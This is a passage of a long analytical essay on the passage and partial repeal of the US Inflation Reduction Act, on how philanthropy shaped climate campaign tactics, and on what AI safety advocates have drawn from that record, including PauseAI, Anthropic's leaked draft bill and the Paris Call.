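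On 13 July 2022 the government reported inflation of 9.1 percent, and the next day Manchin's staff told Petrella, an aide to Schumer, that the climate measures would have to wait. Petrella broke the news on a video call to at least 100 Senate staff, some of whom were in tears. On the morning of Monday 18 July, Manchin's office texted him asking to meet. Manchin and Schumer announced a deal on 27 July, the Senate passed the bill 51–50 on 7 August, and Biden signed it on 16 August.

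Accounting Today described in detail who had lobbied Manchin. Bill Gates had courted him since 2019 and suggested over lunch that coal workers could build nuclear plants, including those of a company Gates had founded. The head of the National Wildlife Federation recruited economists to reassure him about inflation, and another senator brought in Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary. The miners' union stressed money for miners with black lung disease. Fred Krupp, whose coalition had failed in 2010, advised the White House not to declare a climate emergency because it might drive Manchin away. Protesters paddled kayaks up to his houseboat.

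The same account says that two weeks of intense lobbying after the collapse "paid off". But Manchin's office asked to reopen talks after four days, so most of that lobbying came too late to explain why he came back, though it may have helped finish the deal. The slower work before July may have mattered more. The BlueGreen Alliance had spent 18 months earning his trust, and believed he was negotiating in good faith when many Democrats did not.

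### What the deal cost

Democrats made several concessions to win Manchin's vote. The government can lease seabed for wind farms only if it has offered at least 60 million acres for oil and gas drilling in the previous year. Oil and gas companies got about $1.5 billion in grants before they had to pay a new fee on methane leaks. The electric car credit covered only cars that met rules on where they were assembled and where their batteries came from, and few models qualified at first. Schumer also promised a separate bill to speed up permits. It failed, but in 2023 Congress ordered the approval of the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas line through West Virginia that Manchin wanted.

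Groups representing people who live near refineries, wells and pipelines objected. Climate Justice Alliance's *CJA Calls on Schumer & Manchin to Stop Sacrificing Frontline Communities* argued that the bill's harms to these communities far outweighed its benefits. The groups opposed the drilling leases and the subsidies for carbon capture, hydrogen and nuclear power, and complained that nothing in the bill would check whether pollution in their neighbourhoods fell.

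Supporters could answer the climate objection by saying that the law would save far more emissions than it added. The Nation's *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act* cites an estimate of 24 tons saved for every ton emitted. That does not answer the objection about fairness. Basav Sen of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, rejected the idea of "net zero harm" because cleaner heating in one town does not help people breathing fumes in another. Other groups shared some of these complaints but still wanted the bill passed. Earthjustice's *Inflation Reduction Act Contains Strong Climate and Environmental Justice Investments* criticised the giveaways to fossil fuel companies while urging Congress to get the law "over the finish line". No Democrat in either chamber voted against the bill.

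### Who passed it?

Sunrise claimed in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2022) that "Without the GND, there is no IRA." McKibben, in *Zeitgeist Matters*, also gives the group more credit than any other political force. The best evidence for this view is the contrast with 2009, when Democrats had up to 60 senators but many of them voted against using reconciliation for a climate bill. In 2021 they had 50, and The Intercept counted 48 or 49 who supported the climate programme. Democrats passed the IRA with fewer senators than they had when the earlier effort failed, so the number of seats cannot fully explain its passage.

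Other things had changed besides activism. Several Democrats from coal and farm states had lost their seats to Republicans, which left a smaller party that agreed more about the climate. Subsidies are also easier to vote for than a cap on emissions. Congress had extended the wind and solar credits in 2015 and 2020 while Republicans controlled the Senate, so some version of them would probably have passed in 2022 without any sit-ins, and the question is whether the activists made the law larger.

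They have a reasonable case here. When Manchin halved the package in 2021, Democrats dropped paid family leave and an expansion of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, but cut climate spending only from about $600 billion to $555 billion. Yglesias notes that about 2 percent of voters called climate the country's most important problem, so the party was not following public opinion. He calls the law the product of an elite consensus. But activists can influence a party's elite without changing public opinion, and Yglesias grants that they got climate onto the agenda. A veteran Democrat had told him that the reason for backing Sunrise was that the party would otherwise have spent 2021 on another health reform. This evidence is weaker because Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, never opposed the clean energy credits. They may have survived partly because he disliked them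 less than the rest of the package.

Breakthrough Institute's *Joe Manchin* argues that the senator was a better standard-bearer for climate ambition than Sunrise because he supported policies that could get through Congress. His vote was necessary, but so were the other 49, since the law would have failed with one fewer Democratic senator. His position explains why the law was limited much better than it explains why it passed. With two more Democratic senators, the party could have passed the law without him and probably kept the payments to power companies.

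Better evidence could settle some of this. Schumer's internal drafts from before and after November 2018 would show whether the sit-ins changed his plans. Researchers could compare Democrats who faced a likely primary challenge from the left with similar Democrats who did not, and see whether the first group moved further on climate. To assess the final lobbying, they would need to know whom Manchin spoke to between 14 and 18 July. Nearly all the published testimony comes from participants who are proud of the result. On current evidence, there is good reason to credit outsiders with the law's scale and the priority it received, but little reason to credit them with its design, and the effect of the final lobbying is unknown.

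### What Congress took back

When the law passed, most modellers expected it to help bring American emissions to roughly 40 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. The REPEAT Project, a Princeton-led modelling group, estimated that the law itself would cut annual emissions by about one billion tons by then. That is around 15 percent of 2005 emissions, well above the 6 to 11 percentage points in the modelling that Bistline and colleagues cite. The REPEAT estimate depended on the country building power lines more than twice as fast as before.

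On 4 July 2025, Donald Trump signed the budget law he called the One Big Beautiful Bill. It rescinded most of the grants and loans in the Inflation Reduction Act and rewrote the tax credits.

| Credit | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| New and used electric cars | Ended in September 2025 |
| Heat pumps, insulation and rooftop solar for homeowners | Ended in December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects that started construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027 |
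| Factories making clean energy parts | Kept with new restrictions, but wind parts lose it after 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and grid batteries | Kept with new restrictions |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with higher payments for companies that use the carbon dioxide to extract oil |

Carbon Brief reported that the repeal removed virtually all the credits at the core of the Inflation Reduction Act. Bermel (2026) replies in *Glass Half Full*, an MIT commentary, that most of the credits remain. Both can be right, because some credits mattered much more than others. In the model Bermel uses, wind, solar and batteries provide all the new clean capacity up to 2035, with or without the repeal. The surviving credits for nuclear and geothermal power add essentially no capacity by then.

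Bermel compares the power sector under current policy with what it would have been under Biden's policies, including pollution rules that the Trump administration has since repealed. On average from 2025 to 2035, current policy preserves 74 percent of the new clean capacity and 67 percent of the emissions cuts since 2021. Under current policy, coal plants close more slowly and existing fossil plants run more.

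The two-thirds figure includes reductions that would have happened without any climate policy, so the surviving share of the law's own effect could be much smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual emissions would have fallen by 600 million tonnes under Biden's policies and by 350 million with no climate policy, and that they now fall by 400 million. Current policy then preserves 67 percent of the total reduction, but only 50 of the 250 million tonnes attributable to the policies, or 20 percent. An average over the decade also does not show how far apart the two paths are by the end. Bermel expects real construction to fall short of the model for now, because the administration has been freezing permits and stopping work on projects.

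The consultancy Rhodium Group had expected emissions across the whole US economy in 2035 to be 38 to 56 percent below their 2005 level. After the 2025 law and the administration's other changes, it expected a cut of 26 to 35 percent, Latitude Media reported. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026), which covers policies up to June 2026, projects a cut of 27 to 41 percent by 2040. Emissions still fall in these forecasts, but the cut by 2040 may be no larger than the one Rhodium Group had once expected by 2035.

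Bermel concludes that campaigners should focus on permits and power lines instead of trying to restore what they lost. In Heatmap's *A 'Glass Half Full' Isn't Enough to Fight Climate Change* (2026), the head of climate science and policy at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, replied that there was no time left for half measures.

### The defenders who voted for repeal

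Many of the law's supporters had expected the investment it brought to protect it from repeal. Companies would build battery and solar factories, many of them in Republican districts where land was cheap, and local members of Congress would then fight for the credits that paid for them. A Phenomenal World article (2025) by a BlueGreen Alliance employee describes the wider strategy as "co-benefits", which means giving many groups their own reasons to want lower emissions.

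Companies built factories, and most of the announced investment went to Republican districts. About two dozen Republicans in Congress said they wanted to keep clean energy incentives. But almost all of them voted for the repeal, according to *Biden's climate law is dead. The energy transition might not be* (Bittle, 2026).

They had enough votes to stop the bill. The House passed the final version 218 to 214, with two Republicans opposed, so two more switching sides would have produced a tie and defeated it. The Senate split 50–50 and the vice president broke the tie, so any Republican senator who voted for the bill could have defeated it by switching, just as Manchin could have defeated the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022.

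A few did use that leverage. The House's first version would have given wind and solar developers only 60 days to start building. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and the two senators from Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind, pushed for more time, and the final law gave developers a year. Three days after signing it, Trump told the Treasury to enforce the deadlines strictly.

The pattern of surviving credits gives the theory only modest support. Congress kept the credit for factories, as the theory predicts, but ended the credits that helped people buy the cars those factories supply. Nuclear power, carbon capture and crop-based fuels did well, but all three had Republican support long before 2022. Nobody has published good evidence of why negotiators spared particular credits, so that earlier support is as plausible an explanation as the new factories.

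The budget bill also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts, which mattered more to Republicans than the credits did, and ending the credits helped pay for them. A member who voted no to save a battery plant would also have been voting for a tax increase and opposing a president who could back a primary challenger. Washington State's voters, by contrast, could judge their carbon price on its own when they chose to keep it in 2024.

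The law also had little time to build support. Many of the factories had not opened by July 2025, and a plant that has only been announced employs hardly anyone who can complain to a member of Congress. The Center for American Progress's *Lessons From Implementing the Inflation Reduction Act* (2026) looks for ways to make the benefits of a future law more tangible and durable. Faster construction might help, but the vote suggests that a factory protects a subsidy only if the local member fears losing the factory more than defying the party.

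## How funders shaped the movement's tactics

Most climate campaigns run on donated money, and donors often influence tactics as well as budgets. A foundation starts with a theory of change, an account of how its spending will lower emissions. If it thinks good laws matter most, it pays for economists and lawyers. It then picks a measure of success, such as tonnes of emissions avoided or plants closed, and groups learn to do what scores well. Groups that do this can hire staff and plan ahead, while the others shrink. Over a decade, this can change a movement even if funders never tell groups what to do.

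Funders' influence on tactics is hard to prove in any one case, because funders also look for groups that already agree with them. Fred Krupp was making deals with business 20 years before the large climate foundations agreed on a common plan. The foundations did not invent his approach, but their money probably made it more dominant.

### Design to Win

Six American foundations paid for California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), a plan to make climate giving more systematic. It drew on more than 150 experts and sorted options by whether they would prevent long-lived sources of pollution, such as new coal plants, how much they would cost per tonne, and whether they would work in the United States, the European Union, China or India, which together had nearly half of the potential for cuts. Tropical forests were exempt from the last test. The options that passed could cut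 annual emissions by 11 billion tonnes by 2030, about a third of the cuts the plan said were needed. Foundations were giving about $210 million a year, and the plan called for roughly $600 million more. It gave high priority to a cap on carbon and also recommended educating voters, mainly as a way to get better policy.

The next year the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created the ClimateWorks Foundation to carry out the plan and pledged more than $1.1 billion over five years. The Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics* describes the foundation's $500 million share as the largest grant in its history. ClimateWorks paid the consultancy McKinsey nearly $45 million, mostly for a strategy that divided the world into six regions and five sectors and estimated the possible savings in each square. Staff called it the "Sudoku", according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,"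 ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020). Such a grid has a place for a building code in China but not for an organiser who spends two years getting a senator's constituents to care about the climate.

The same article quotes Gayle Peterson, who wrote a critical case study of ClimateWorks for Hewlett and Packard, calling ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". Only a small part of the billion went toward the American cap-and-trade bill. Bartosiewicz and Miley report that ClimateWorks put about $15 million into American cap-and-trade efforts in 2008, nearly a fifth of its spending. In a survey of funders, total funding for all federal and state climate policy in 2009 and 2010 came to around $99 million.

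The funders were also closely connected. In 2008 and 2009 the Energy Foundation, which passes money on to campaign groups, raised $193 million, more than $160 million of it from four other foundations with similar plans. Betsy Taylor, who advises environmental donors, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that this produced "groupthink". Ron Kroese of the McKnight Foundation defended pooling, saying it keeps costs down and makes each donation more effective.

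### Before and after the defeat

Climate funders did spend money on reaching the public, despite complaints that they ignored it. In Skocpol's rough inventory of the new organisations that funders built before 2009 for the climate and health campaigns, Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had about $80–100 million a year, far more than the whole health coalition HCAN. But the Alliance spent most of its money on advertisements, in which it asked people to care about the climate without explaining what the bill would do for them.

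By contrast, Atlantic Philanthropies chose in 2008 to fund HCAN's 50-state plan over a group that offered to spread information in 15 battleground states without taking a position on the details of a bill. It was HCAN's main funder and eventually gave it $27 million. If it had chosen the other plan, the network that Skocpol credits with helping to save the health law might never have existed.

Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, counted grants made before and after the 2010 defeat. His first study, published in 2011, traced $368 million from foundations aligned with Design to Win. More than half of it went to 25 groups, and very little went to grassroots organising. Critics did not dispute the count of grants, but they attacked the study's claim that environmental groups had matched their opponents' spending, and Skocpol agrees that the study overstated the groups' resources.

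In the second study, *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, Nisbet (2018) sorted 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million in total, that 19 foundations made from 2011 to 2015. The table shows some of his categories.

| Main purpose of the grant | Millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25 percent |
| Mobilising the public on climate or clean energy | 38.3 | 7 percent |
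| Fairness for low-income and minority communities | 16.2 | 3 percent |
| Promoting or defending EPA climate rules | 5.4 | 1 percent |
| Promoting a carbon tax or cap-and-trade | 0.7 | 0.1 percent |

These foundations had almost stopped paying for advocacy of carbon pricing, which had been the centre of their strategy a few years earlier. Their shift towards small activist groups was much smaller. Of the $23.3 million for mobilising people on climate change specifically, $10 million went to the Nature Conservancy and about $8 million to the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for large environmental organisations. Among the 19 foundations, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, whose money originally came from oil, was the main backer of 350.org.

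Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but the amounts he lists for them add up to $230 million, or 41 percent, which is still a large share. His data also lack several years of records for some foundations and exclude individual donors, who can matter as much as foundations. The hedge fund manager Julian Robertson, for example, gave the Environmental Defense Fund more than $40 million between 2005 and 2009. An earlier study by Delfin and Tang, which Nisbet cites, found that the same foundations supported local activists as well as national groups, in a more mixed pattern than the foundations' critics described.

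### Bloomberg counts plants

In Nisbet's second study, the Sierra Club received $48.9 million, more than twice as much as any other group. So a rich organisation with professional lawyers can run an outsider campaign.

The club took about $26 million in much-criticised donations from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010, mostly from people connected with Chesapeake Energy. A new director, Michael Brune, ended the arrangement. When Michael Bloomberg gave his $50 million in 2011, the partners announced goals of expanding the campaign from 15 states to 45, doubling its staff to 200 and getting a third of the country's coal plants retired by 2020.

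Bloomberg added $30 million in 2015. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *America is Halfway to Moving Beyond Coal* (2017) announced another $64 million from him. The campaign reported then that 262 coal plants had closed or were slated to close, leaving 261. Two later commitments of $500 million each, in 2019 and 2023, paid for a wider effort called Beyond Carbon.

Counting plants is a better measure than counting newspaper articles, because a closure is a real decision that outsiders can check. But the count gives a small plant the same weight as a huge one, and it rewards a campaign for choosing plants that were about to close. The 2017 statement describes the retirements as "secured by" the campaign and its allies, and credits them with preventing 7,029 premature deaths, with no deduction for the effect of cheap gas. Donors who want countable results give a campaign little reason to make that deduction.

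### Small grants for disruption

The Climate Emergency Fund began in 2019 with about $500,000 from Aileen Getty, whose grandfather made his fortune in oil. Its early grants supported Extinction Rebellion, and later recipients included Just Stop Oil and Last Generation, a German group that blocked roads. By August 2022 the fund had given just over $7 million to dozens of groups, and that September the film director Adam McKay pledged another $4 million. By comparison, the Environmental Defense Fund spent $43.8 million on climate work in 2009.

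Small grants can matter a great deal to groups that organise disruptive protests. A road blockade needs volunteers, training and a few organisers on modest pay, and few foundations other than the Climate Emergency Fund would support one. In 2022 Just Stop Oil named the fund as its main source of money.

Critics say that protest paid for by an heiress is not grassroots. The fund says it pays only for legal activities such as recruitment and training, and most of the people who risked prison for Just Stop Oil were volunteers. The objection is stronger when it concerns who sets the strategy, because a group that depends on one large donor rather than thousands of small ones has to keep producing the kind of protest that the donor wants. Still, the founders of Extinction Rebellion had settled on mass arrest before the fund existed, so the fund chose an existing strategy to support. Trevor Neilson,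 who helped found the fund, later called Just Stop Oil's protests counterproductive.

### Tonnes per dollar

Defenders of expert policy work say that it is cheap, effective and scarce. *Design to Win* made the case with past successes. Foundations had spent $12 million supporting American appliance efficiency standards, which would cut emissions by 330 million tonnes in 2030. California Environmental Associates divided the emissions cut by the spending and got about 28 tonnes per dollar, or less than 4 cents a tonne. Support for state and federal renewable energy requirements came to 24 tonnes per dollar.

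This gives the grants credit for the entire policy. Officials, legislators and manufacturers also helped to create the standards, and some version might have passed without foundation money. If the grants deserve 5 percent of the credit, they avoided 16.5 million tonnes at 73 cents each. The list also includes only successes. If funders had to pay for five such campaigns to win one, the cost rises to $3.64 a tonne. Both adjustments are guesses, and together they raise the cost per tonne a hundredfold. Counting the savings from years other than 2030 would lower it. Even so, $3.64 is far below the average carbon price of nearly $21, which helps explain why donors find policy work attractive.

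Some donors now use estimates of this kind to choose charities. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimated that the Clean Air Task Force, an American policy group, could avoid emissions for very roughly a dollar a tonne. That figure also depends on how much credit the group deserves for laws that many people worked on. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* puts the fund's spending at $40 million that year. Giving Green, another adviser, recommended both the Task Force and the educational arm of the Sunrise Movement in 2020, but later dropped Sunrise.

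The method is harder to apply to organising. An analyst can estimate what an appliance standard saves and then debate how much of that saving to credit to the campaign for it. For a network of volunteers, the analyst must also guess which laws it might help to pass in ten years' time. A realistic estimate would have a very wide range, so a cautious funder would probably fund work on the standard, even though it may not be the better investment.

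### Is expertise what's missing?

Critics say that foundations prefer access to officials and technical solutions, and neglect the people who could pressure officials, and some funders agree. Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, quotes Nisbet's complaint that the big environmental groups' theory of social change was "far too much inside the Beltway", and reports that a climate officer at the Packard Foundation agreed.

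What is most useful to fund depends largely on what the movement lacks. In 2009 the climate movement had plenty of experts but lacked votes in the Senate, so another million dollars for policy analysis would have achieved very little. In 2021 Democrats had a narrow majority that wanted to act, and people who could design a tax credit or model its effects became very valuable. Funders can't easily wait to see which they will need, because an expert staff and a volunteer network both take years to build, and that is a good argument for funding some of each.

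It is a weaker argument for setting aside a fixed share of funding for grassroots groups. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a watchdog on foundations, proposed this in a 2012 report. Skocpol objected that the proposal would fund small justice groups more or less regardless of whether they could help pass a climate law. Some of these groups would reply that they exist to protect their neighbourhoods from pollution, and that a national law is not their only goal.

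### Who gets the money now

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1 percent of all charitable giving worldwide. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports that foundations gave $6 billion of this, more than twice as much as in 2020. The estimate for individuals therefore ranges from $5.7 billion to $12.4 billion.

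The share that reaches grassroots groups is even less certain. Climate Justice Alliance, a coalition of such groups, puts it at 3 percent for 50 influential American foundations. NCRP, the watchdog that Skocpol criticised, looked at ClimateWorks' grants. *Less Than 2 Percent of Global Giving Goes to Curb Climate Change*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, cites an older study of 12 large environmental funders.

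| Whose grants | Which recipients count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ClimateWorks | "Frontline" organisations | 1 percent |
| ClimateWorks | Frontline organisations and groups with some link to them | 4 percent |
| 12 environmental funders, 2016–2017 | Environmental justice groups | 1.3 percent |
| 50 American foundations | Grassroots climate justice groups | 3 percent |

Widening the definition quadruples the figure for ClimateWorks. Two of these sources also campaign for more money for such groups. ClimateWorks' head, Helen Mountford, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion*, that donors rarely label grants in a way that would let ClimateWorks calculate the share. All the estimates are low, but none measures spending on outsider tactics. They would leave out most of Bloomberg's money for the Sierra Club and include a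 grant that a neighbourhood group spends on solar panels.

### Pressure from Washington

Since 2025 American climate funders have become political targets. In May of that year the House passed a version of Donald Trump's budget bill that would have raised the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39 to 10 percent, but the Senate removed the increase. In June Senator Ted Cruz used a hearing to accuse Energy Foundation China, which grew out of the Energy Foundation, of spreading Chinese influence through American climate groups. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate the funders of organised political violence. His memorandum did not name climate groups, but foundations on the left feared that officials would interpret it broadly.

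Some funders changed course. Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy closed its climate programme in March 2025, and Founders Pledge gave $3.5 million to help launch a successor, the Innovation Initiative. Founders Pledge's fund manager, Johannes Ackva, had argued before Trump's election for supporting conservative environmental groups, so that climate policy would have defenders in both parties. Foundations had long neglected these groups. In Nisbet's data for 2011 to 2015, grants for engaging conservatives and Republicans came to about $1.2 million, or 0.2 percent of the total.

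The pressure does not seem to have reduced total climate giving. Menon and Dooley report early signs that it held steady or grew in 2025. But a foundation worried about an investigation could move its grants from protest groups and lawsuits to research without changing the total.

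## How people trying to govern AI have used the climate record

People worried about AI have mostly followed an insider strategy. Some do safety research at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Others advise governments or write proposals at policy institutes. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late-2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, credits insiders with helping to bring about Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Like several climate victories, these have been fragile. Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the EU planned to weaken and delay its act.

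The outsiders are newer and fewer. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the development of frontier models until it is safe to continue, and it forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. In March 2026 Trazzi organised a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. By comparison, the police arrested several times that many Extinction Rebellion supporters in April 2019.

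Broader campaigns are forming too. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

### Elmore's case for going public

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued for public advocacy in 2023. She said people worried about AI had kept to inside methods because for years hardly anyone else took the danger seriously, and they continued to do so even after ChatGPT changed that. She argued that this left public advocacy neglected, so extra effort there would go further.

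She also thinks it helps the insiders. A company under no pressure has little reason to let independent evaluators test its models, but one with a bad reputation might invite them in. Her main example is the animal welfare movement, where one group campaigns against the meat producer Tyson while another welcomes Tyson's investment in meat grown without animals.

Elmore also borrows from environmental law. She cites an estimate that American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental review of a large project. She sees the delay as a benefit because she wants AI development to slow down, though most people see it as a drawback. Climate campaigners, who now need permits for wind farms and power lines, might warn her that such delays are hard to limit to the projects she opposes.

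Her evidence of public support comes from polls, including one from August 2023 in which 58 percent of Americans backed a six-month pause. Such polls may overstate support among voters. Washington State's carbon fee did far better in surveys than at the ballot box.

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that the work had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. Similarly, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

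Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, the group that surveyed the public about Just Stop Oil, admires the climate movement's variety of tactics. Some groups change how people think and others win specific policies, and she thinks this works because they all want to limit warming. But the movement has been less united than her account suggests, as the split over Washington State's carbon tax showed.

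Some writers think AI campaigners should copy the climate movement's patience instead. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that panic is a poor strategy and that campaigners should build lasting organisations and relationships. But *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, points out that people working on AI safety may have less time to learn.

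### Leicht's case against a movement

In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would do more harm than good. He says movements hold on to simple demands, while the useful demands on AI keep changing. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already be out of date. Progress is also hard to see, because nobody can watch the risk of an AI catastrophe fall. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths.

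He expects other causes to take over the movement as a result. Most people who dislike AI are worried about their jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and a movement would need their support. Its founders could end up with a large campaign for policies that do little about the dangers they care about.

Leicht also worries that a movement paid for by AI safety donors would look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he thinks they did so because opposition to the ban seemed genuinely popular. If those donors had been organising the opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it. He would rather see narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, which began in youth advocacy.

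He mentions the climate movement only briefly, when discussing the radical flank effect. He says vocal activists can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, which is unlikely when the same donors fund both.

### Who has the better of it?

Elmore had already answered the point about changing demands. She thinks advocates should tell politicians what the public wants and leave the details to others. This worked for the Big Ask, which began with a crude public demand for annual cuts and still ended with a carefully designed law, but Friends of the Earth had people who could help draft it.

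Climate history is less clear on whether other causes would take over. The Green New Deal tied climate policy to many other causes, yet Democrats mostly protected the climate spending when they shrank their spending package in 2021. But in Washington State, some groups opposed a carbon tax that did not fund their other priorities.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies will shape what it does. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out." John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but wants to reach people through their concerns about children, jobs and data centres. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, so a movement that talks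 almost only about extinction will probably stay small.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, thinks such an alliance would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. Rogers replies that technical experts underestimate the public. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* agrees with the sceptics on one point, advising AI activists to avoid taking public positions on unrelated issues.

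I find Leicht more convincing on what a coalition might end up demanding than on whether to have one. Other people are already organising against AI companies and don't need permission from safety researchers. The harder problem is how to keep catastrophic risk among the coalition's demands once it has some power, and neither side has a worked-out answer.

### Little evidence on AI protests

There is very little evidence on how AI protests affect public opinion. None of the people in this argument cites a survey or experiment on it, so they rely on studies of other movements. The results of those studies are more mixed than Leicht implies. The British surveys on Just Stop Oil suggested a small positive radical flank effect, but the large French experiment found none.

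Rogers cites Insulate Britain as an example of a positive effect. Social Change Lab credits the group's road blockades with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which moderate groups won policy changes. But gas prices were soaring, which would have made insulation a bigger issue even without the blockades, and Insulate Britain said that its direct action had failed.

The AI protests may also have been too small to have a measurable effect. Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade coincided with only a small change in the polls, and a march of 200 people in San Francisco would barely show up in them. In a 2025 report in Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab staff described resistance to AI as scattered and local, with nothing yet connecting it.

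Violence is getting more attention than the marches. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, while many social media users cheered it. Leicht fears this kind of event, but a collection of online comments cannot show whether moderate groups lost any support because of it.

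### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has long argued that building leading models gives it access to policy discussions in Washington, where it can press for strong rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that the company had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the draft contained proposals it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

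*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay the evaluators. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

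Safety advocates objected that Congress already had a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from releasing it. Hashim still prefers Anthropic's draft in some respects, including its rules on company security.

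Like the companies behind the 2009 cap-and-trade blueprint, Anthropic wanted one national law instead of many state laws, and protection from an agency whose policy can change with each president. Its motives may not be purely selfish. Hashim thinks the company is protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it, and a court could also stop a government from blocking a model to punish its maker.

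However, environmental groups had helped to write the 2009 blueprint and could not easily abandon it. The safety groups had no such stake in Anthropic's draft, so they could attack it at once. USCAP's environmentalists made concessions in the hope of Republican votes, but the FRONTIER Act already had a Republican sponsor before Anthropic's draft leaked. That makes it harder to defend a weaker bill as the only one that could pass.

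Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The company responded quickly to outside criticism, but it has only promised new wording, and that promise does not commit it to licensing evaluators or making it easier to block a model.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the signing of a declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta had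 not signed.

The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, including during training. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration does not say who decides what is appropriate. It sets no deadlines and no limit on the risk a company may take, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak.

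Oil companies' climate pledges were at least more specific. BP's target for cutting production had a figure and a date, so everyone could see when the company abandoned it. An AI company could barely test its models and still say it had kept to the Paris Call. The promise of a shutdown mechanism is easier to check, if outsiders get access.

The two also share a problem with those who stay out. When BP planned to produce less oil, its rivals could produce more. If the companies that signed the Paris Call delayed a model to test it, Google and Meta would be free to release theirs. (Both may do plenty of testing anyway, but not because of this declaration.)

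Vague promises sometimes become useful later. Urgenda, for example, took the Dutch government to court and cited what the government had accepted in UN talks. The Netherlands has also signed the Paris Call, but the declaration contains no figure that a judge could enforce. It would be more useful if its signatories wrote the common evaluation standards it calls for and national regulators then made them compulsory.

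### The data centre votes

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided dozens of local measures on data centres. In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), Lundry, who built an online tracker of the votes, counts 47 measures in ten states and reports that the side favouring restrictions won 46. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relays CNBC's count of 41. The restrictions won 73 percent of about 260,000 votes.

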